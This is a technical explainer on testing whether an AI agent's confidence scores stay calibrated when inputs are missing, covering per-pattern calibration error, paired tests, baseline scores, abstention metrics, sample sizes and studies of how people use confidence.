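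If the developer lets the agent act alone whenever its confidence is at least 0.75, the agent will act on all 200 incomplete cases and get 120 of them wrong. The pooled ECE does not reveal this because the two calibration errors cancel.

### Calibration for each missingness pattern

A score is calibrated within a missingness pattern if it matches accuracy among the cases with exactly those inputs missing. For every confidence c and every pattern m,

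P(right | confidence = c, pattern = m) = c.

Ordinary calibration requires confidence to match accuracy only on average over the patterns of missing inputs. A stricter condition requires them to match within each pattern, just as Zaffran and colleagues want prediction sets to achieve their target coverage on each pattern.

Confidence on incomplete inputs can be tested by computing the expected calibration error (ECE) separately for each pattern of missing inputs. In the example, the two ECEs are 0.1 and 0.4, and their average weighted by the number of cases is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. The results should also include the worst ECE, because a rare pattern has little effect on the average.

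### When there are too many patterns

Many patterns of missing fields are too rare to test separately, a problem that *Fair Conformal Prediction for Incomplete Covariate Data* (2025) also describes for prediction sets. Suppose each of ten fields is missing 10% of the time, independently of the others. Of 1,000 decisions, about 349 will have complete inputs. Each field will be the only one missing in about 39, and each pair of fields will be the only two missing in about 4.

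A developer can test the common patterns of missing fields separately and group the remaining decisions by missing field. Each field is missing from about 100 of the 1,000 decisions, which is enough for a rough check. The groups overlap, which is fine as long as the developer doesn't add their counts together.

Grouping decisions by missing field can hide errors in the same way as pooling. Suppose the billing address is missing from 100 decisions, all with confidence 0.8. In 80 of them nothing else is missing, and 90% of those are right. The other 20 also lack the device check, and 40% of those are right. Accuracy across all 100 is 80%, so the score looks calibrated. Fan and colleagues likewise note that, for prediction sets, a guarantee for each missing field doesn't generally hold for each full pattern of missing fields. Combinations that a developer has reason to worry about, such as missing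 results from two checks that run on the same server, therefore need their own test.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Even if a score is calibrated in all 20 groups tested, about one group will fall outside its 95% margin of error by chance. A group that falls outside this margin needs a second test on new cases.

### Hidden regions of miscalibration

Some gaps, such as a document a search missed, leave no record, so a developer can't group cases by them. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) proposes a way to look for over- and underconfidence without choosing groups in advance.

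The method first subtracts the confidence of each decision from its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). At a confidence of 0.8, the difference is +0.2 for a right decision and −0.8 for a wrong one. A single difference is mostly luck, but averaging over many similar cases reduces the effect of luck. For the 200 incomplete cases in the example, the average is 0.4 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.4, so the confidence is too high by 0.4 on average.

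Deciding which cases count as similar is difficult. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar train a neural network to place the inputs on a map so that averages over neighbouring cases are as far from zero as possible. The training penalises neighbourhoods with too few cases, because otherwise the network could place every case on its own and the averages would reflect chance. On an artificial dataset with three clusters and known errors, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors.

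They then applied the method to 12 language models on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst group was at least 0.06 higher than in the whole test set, and that group held 41% of the test cases on average. A large share is partly expected because the method sorts cases into only three groups: overconfident, underconfident and neither. Still, it shows that the problem isn't confined to a few unusual questions.

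Correcting confidence region by region lowered the error in both the overconfident and underconfident groups. Corrections based on the score alone improved overall calibration but often worsened it for cases that had been well calibrated.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used models that had not had preference training, and they didn't remove any inputs. A developer could add the mask and the status of each tool to what the network reads, but would have to check that this works. The method finds where confidence is wrong but doesn't explain why, so someone still has to read the cases in the region and look for a cause, such as a database they all depend on.

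### A test protocol

The following steps need a set of cases with complete inputs and known outcomes.

1. Run the same cases with complete inputs and again with some removed. Any change then comes from the gap, and not from a harder set of cases.
2. Remove inputs at random, and also copy the gaps that occur in deployment. Random gaps show how much each input matters, while copied ones reproduce the combinations the agent will meet.
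3. Include a run with no inputs at all. If the model still answers correctly, as it did on 54 of van Buuren's 400 questions, high confidence after a removal is no mistake.
4. Report missing, irrelevant and false inputs separately. A correction fitted to missing inputs may do nothing for false ones, which can make wrong answers score higher than right ones.
5. Work out the correct decision again after each removal, because the gap may have changed it.
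6. Compare the agent's score with a constant score and with one based only on completeness. A score that can't beat them adds no information.
7. Weight the results by how often each gap occurs in deployment, since a test set usually contains far more gaps than real work does.

### What paired cases add

Suppose removing an input lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. If the developer tested with the input on one set of 200 cases and without it on another, the 5-percentage-point drop would have a margin of error of about 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance. If the developer used the same 200 cases for both tests, and removing the input turned ten right decisions into wrong ones and changed nothing else, the margin would be about 3 points.

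*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) extends pairing by running the model on every possible combination of the available kinds of data for each participant with complete data. It then measures the effect of restoring each missing kind from the same person's record. Four kinds of data require 15 runs per person, which is feasible, but ten fields would require 1,023.

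Pairing can also reveal errors that are missed when calibration is checked separately for each pattern of missing inputs. Suppose an agent answers 90% of a set of questions correctly when it has a certain paragraph. Without the paragraph, it remains 90% accurate on half the questions, which it can answer from memory, but its accuracy on the other half falls to 30%. If the agent lowers its confidence from 0.9 to 0.6 on every question, it is calibrated overall both with and without the paragraph, but without it, its confidence is 0.3 too low on the first half and 0.3 too high on the second.

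Li and colleagues prove that the squared error of a confidence score consists of the error in each question's average and the error in how confidence changes between versions of the question. Calibration does not limit the second part. They test that part by correlating changes in confidence with changes in accuracy, which requires several answers to each version.

They also keep all versions of a question together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, a correction could learn how hard each question is from one version and seem to work well on another.

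### Real gaps and artificial ones

When the absence of an input is itself evidence, deleting that input from complete cases doesn't reproduce the cases where it is really missing. In the bank-statement example, about 99% of payments with a statement were legitimate, against 67% of those without one. A developer who tests the agent by deleting statements can only use payments that had one, about 99% of which are legitimate. An agent that has correctly learned to give 0.67 when a statement is missing will then look underconfident by 0.32, and raising its confidence to match the test would make it overconfident about real payments without a statement.

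The test therefore needs some cases in which the input really was missing. These cases have no complete version to compare with, and their outcomes may be hard to get. A payment company seldom finds out whether a payment it declined was legitimate. It may have to investigate a random sample of declined payments, which is expensive.

### When the removal changes the correct decision

Suppose a company's rules send any payment over $5,000 to a person if the device check is missing. Deleting the device check from a $6,000 payment changes the correct decision from "approve" to "hand over". A test that still used "approve" as the correct answer would mark the agent wrong for following the rules.

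Leaving out the check doesn't change whether the payment is legitimate, though. If the agent gives a probability that the payment is legitimate, the test should compare that probability with whether it was, with or without the check. Comparing it with the agent's own decision on the complete inputs would measure stability, and the right test for that is Burnett and colleagues' missing value calibration error.

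Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the right option with "insufficient information", which made the new option the correct answer. LLaMA-3-8B chose it in only 15.6% of cases. The model's average stated confidence was about 0.97, but the average token probability of its chosen option was 0.28, just above the 0.25 of an even split between four options. The calibration gap is therefore about 0.81 for stated confidence and 0.12 for token probability, so a test report has to specify which signal was used.

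### Scores to beat

In the opening example, a constant confidence score of 0.8 has a Brier score of 0.160. A score based only on completeness, 0.9 for complete cases and 0.4 for incomplete ones, has a Brier score of 0.120. An agent's confidence scores need a Brier score below 0.120 to show that they reflect more than whether an input is missing. The developer should set the comparison confidence scores using separate cases, so that they aren't fitted to the test cases.

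Lin and colleagues found that the step number alone sometimes predicted an agent's success better than its stated confidence did. For agents that take many steps or hold conversations, evaluators also have to make this comparison at each checkpoint or turn, because pooling the steps or turns hides overconfidence in the later ones.

The average error can depend heavily on how cases with gaps are weighted. If the error is 0.1 on complete inputs and 0.4 on inputs with gaps, a test set split evenly between them gives an average of 0.25. If only 2% of real decisions have gaps, the average weighted to match them is about 0.106. The 0.4 error on inputs with gaps still matters if those few decisions involve large sums.

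### What each measure can and can't catch

| Measure | Question it answers | How a poor score can do well |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | Does confidence match accuracy? | Report the overall accuracy every time |
| Brier score | How close are the scores to the outcomes? | Use a test with mostly easy cases |
| AUROC | Do right decisions get higher scores than wrong ones? | Mix easy complete cases with hard incomplete ones |
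| Confident-error rate | How often is the agent wrong with high confidence? | Keep every score just below the cut-off |
| Error at each rate of abstention | How many errors remain after the least confident decisions go to a person? | Report only the most flattering rate |

The next table shows the first four measures for the 1,000 decisions. The confident-error rate is the share of all decisions that are wrong and have a confidence of at least 0.8.

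| Score | Pooled ECE | ECE by pattern | Brier score | AUROC | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for everything | 0 | 0.16 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 20% |
| 0.79 for everything | 0.01 | 0.166 | 0.160 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.9 if complete, 0.4 if not | 0 | 0 | 0.120 | 0.75 | 8% |

*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on correcting classifiers' confidence, points out that a pooled expected calibration error (ECE) of zero proves little, but a very high one is still a sign of trouble.

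The Brier score is harder to manipulate, but it also rewards accuracy, so it can't show on its own whether an agent's calibration got worse when an input disappeared. Suppose an agent always reports its average accuracy as its confidence, and that accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. Its Brier score worsens from 0.09 to 0.24, even though the agent is perfectly calibrated both times.

The score cannot separate right from wrong decisions within either pattern, where its AUROC is 0.5, even though the AUROC in the last row is a respectable 0.75. Testing whether the agent can pick out its mistakes among incomplete cases requires computing the AUROC on those cases alone.

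With a cut-off of 0.8, lowering every score from 0.80 to 0.79 removes all the confident errors without improving any decision. A similar effect may have helped GPT-5 in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' test, where its average confidence was below the 0.8 cut-off when the right option was missing. The rate of confident errors should therefore be reported with the number of decisions above the cut-off, and ideally with results for several cut-offs.

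### Error at each rate of abstention

This measure comes closest to how people use confidence scores. The developer ranks the decisions by confidence, hands the lowest-ranked ones to a person and counts the errors among the rest, then repeats this for every possible share of decisions handed over.

Reporting accuracy for only one share of answered questions can mislead, because a method's gain can vary with that share. On questions that need three paragraphs, Li and colleagues' training raised accuracy from 55.2% to 68.9% when the model answered only the tenth it was most confident about, but only from 39.4% to 42.6% when it answered the most confident half.

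The error rate also depends on which decisions are counted. If an agent keeps 500 of 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of those 500 wrong, the errors that nobody checks are 10% of the decisions it keeps and 5% of all decisions. The 10% figure is the relevant one for a customer whose payment the agent has just decided, while the 5% figure is more useful for comparing whole systems.

Researchers often summarise the curve by averaging the error rate among the kept decisions over all rates of abstention. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue that this gives confident errors too much weight. They propose counting the errors among the kept decisions as a share of all decisions, then averaging that share. The table shows both averages for ten decisions, one of them wrong.

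| Rank of the wrong decision by confidence | Usual average | Traub and colleagues' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.293 | 0.10 |
| 2nd | 0.193 | 0.09 |
| 9th | 0.021 | 0.02 |
| 10th (least confident) | 0.010 | 0.01 |

Moving the error from first place to second cuts the usual average by a third. The other average falls by the same amount for each place the error moves down. In Traub and colleagues' tests of 13 confidence scores, the choice of average substantially changed the scores' rankings on five of six datasets. A developer who has settled on a cut-off needs neither average and can report the error rate and the share of decisions kept at that cut-off.

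All of this assumes that a rule outside the model acts on the score, but the model itself may not act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the penalty for wrong answers and found that the models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated as before, but the models did not use it to decide when to abstain. If the agent itself decides when to stop, the test has to record those decisions as well as the scores.

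### How many cases are enough

For n independent cases with an accuracy of p, the usual 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 200 cases and an accuracy of 40%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. With 20 cases, it is about 21 points, which is small enough to expose the error of 0.4 in the opening example but not an error of 0.1. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 370 cases for a single pattern.

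Even these margins are too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known accuracies. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails when a model gets everything right, because the margin is then zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is just as easy to compute. For 20 right answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%, and for 8 out of 20, from 22% to 61%.

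Each original case counts once toward the number of cases, however many degraded versions it has. If a developer degrades 20 payments in ten different ways, the 200 results provide less information than 200 independent ones, because a payment that is hard to judge will probably be hard in all ten versions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard adjustment for such related results gave unreliable confidence intervals in small tests, and they suggest using Bayesian methods instead.

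Small samples also raise the ECE. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.4 will show an average error of about 0.09 on 20 cases by chance, compared with about 0.03 on 200 cases. A rare pattern can therefore look worse calibrated than a common one just because it has fewer cases.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that models can take some actions so rarely that standard calibration measures won't pick them up. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 decisions, a test with 200 cases has only an 18% chance of showing it.

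### Whether the scores help people

A score can pass all the tests described so far and still not help the person reading it. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a suggestion from a simulated AI, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right.

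In the study, confidence counted as calibrated when a right suggestion had high confidence or a wrong one had low confidence, and as miscalibrated when the reverse was true. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles but by only 2 on the miscalibrated ones. High confidence led more people to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and low confidence led many to reject suggestions that would have corrected them.

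The benefit of ordinary calibration is probably smaller than this. An agent that is right in 90% of the decisions it scores 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, but under this study's definition it would be miscalibrated on the other 10%. Fregosi and colleagues compared confidence that was always high for right answers and low for wrong ones with confidence that was always the reverse. They also used different puzzles for the two conditions, in a fixed order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles.

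On a four-point scale, participants rated the usefulness of high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87, but calibration made a difference of only 0.12. Asking reviewers whether they like the scores is therefore a poor way to find out whether the scores help.

An overconfident agent may also affect its reviewers' confidence in themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues found in a randomised experiment (*As Confidence Aligns*, 2025) that people's confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's. However, Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes research in which uncalibrated confidence could improve people's decisions, perhaps because an exaggerated signal gets their attention. A developer can try exaggerating the confidence shown on screen, but the stored score should stay calibrated because automatic rules depend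 on it.

According to AWS's guide *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, whether to show a reviewer the agent's own confidence depends on what the reviewer has to decide. When the reviewer is judging whether a recommendation is correct, a low score is a useful sign that it may be wrong. When the reviewer is deciding whether to allow a high-risk action, AWS considers the score less useful, reasoning that the agent wouldn't have proposed an action it thought was wrong. It recommends independent signals instead, such as policy checks, detection of unusual behaviour and warnings that somebody may be manipulating the agent.

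The advice is sound, but the reason given for it is slightly overstated, because an agent can propose one action with a confidence of 0.6 and another with 0.99. A better reason is that false inputs can make an agent confident and wrong, so its score is least reliable when somebody is trying to deceive it.

AWS also suggests showing a score for how well the agent's source material supports its response. This score can catch an invented device check, but not the absence of a decisive document. For incomplete inputs, a plain note such as "device check timed out" may help a reviewer more than either number. A developer can test this by giving reviewers the same incomplete cases with the score, with the note, with both or with neither, and counting the errors they catch and the right decisions they overturn.
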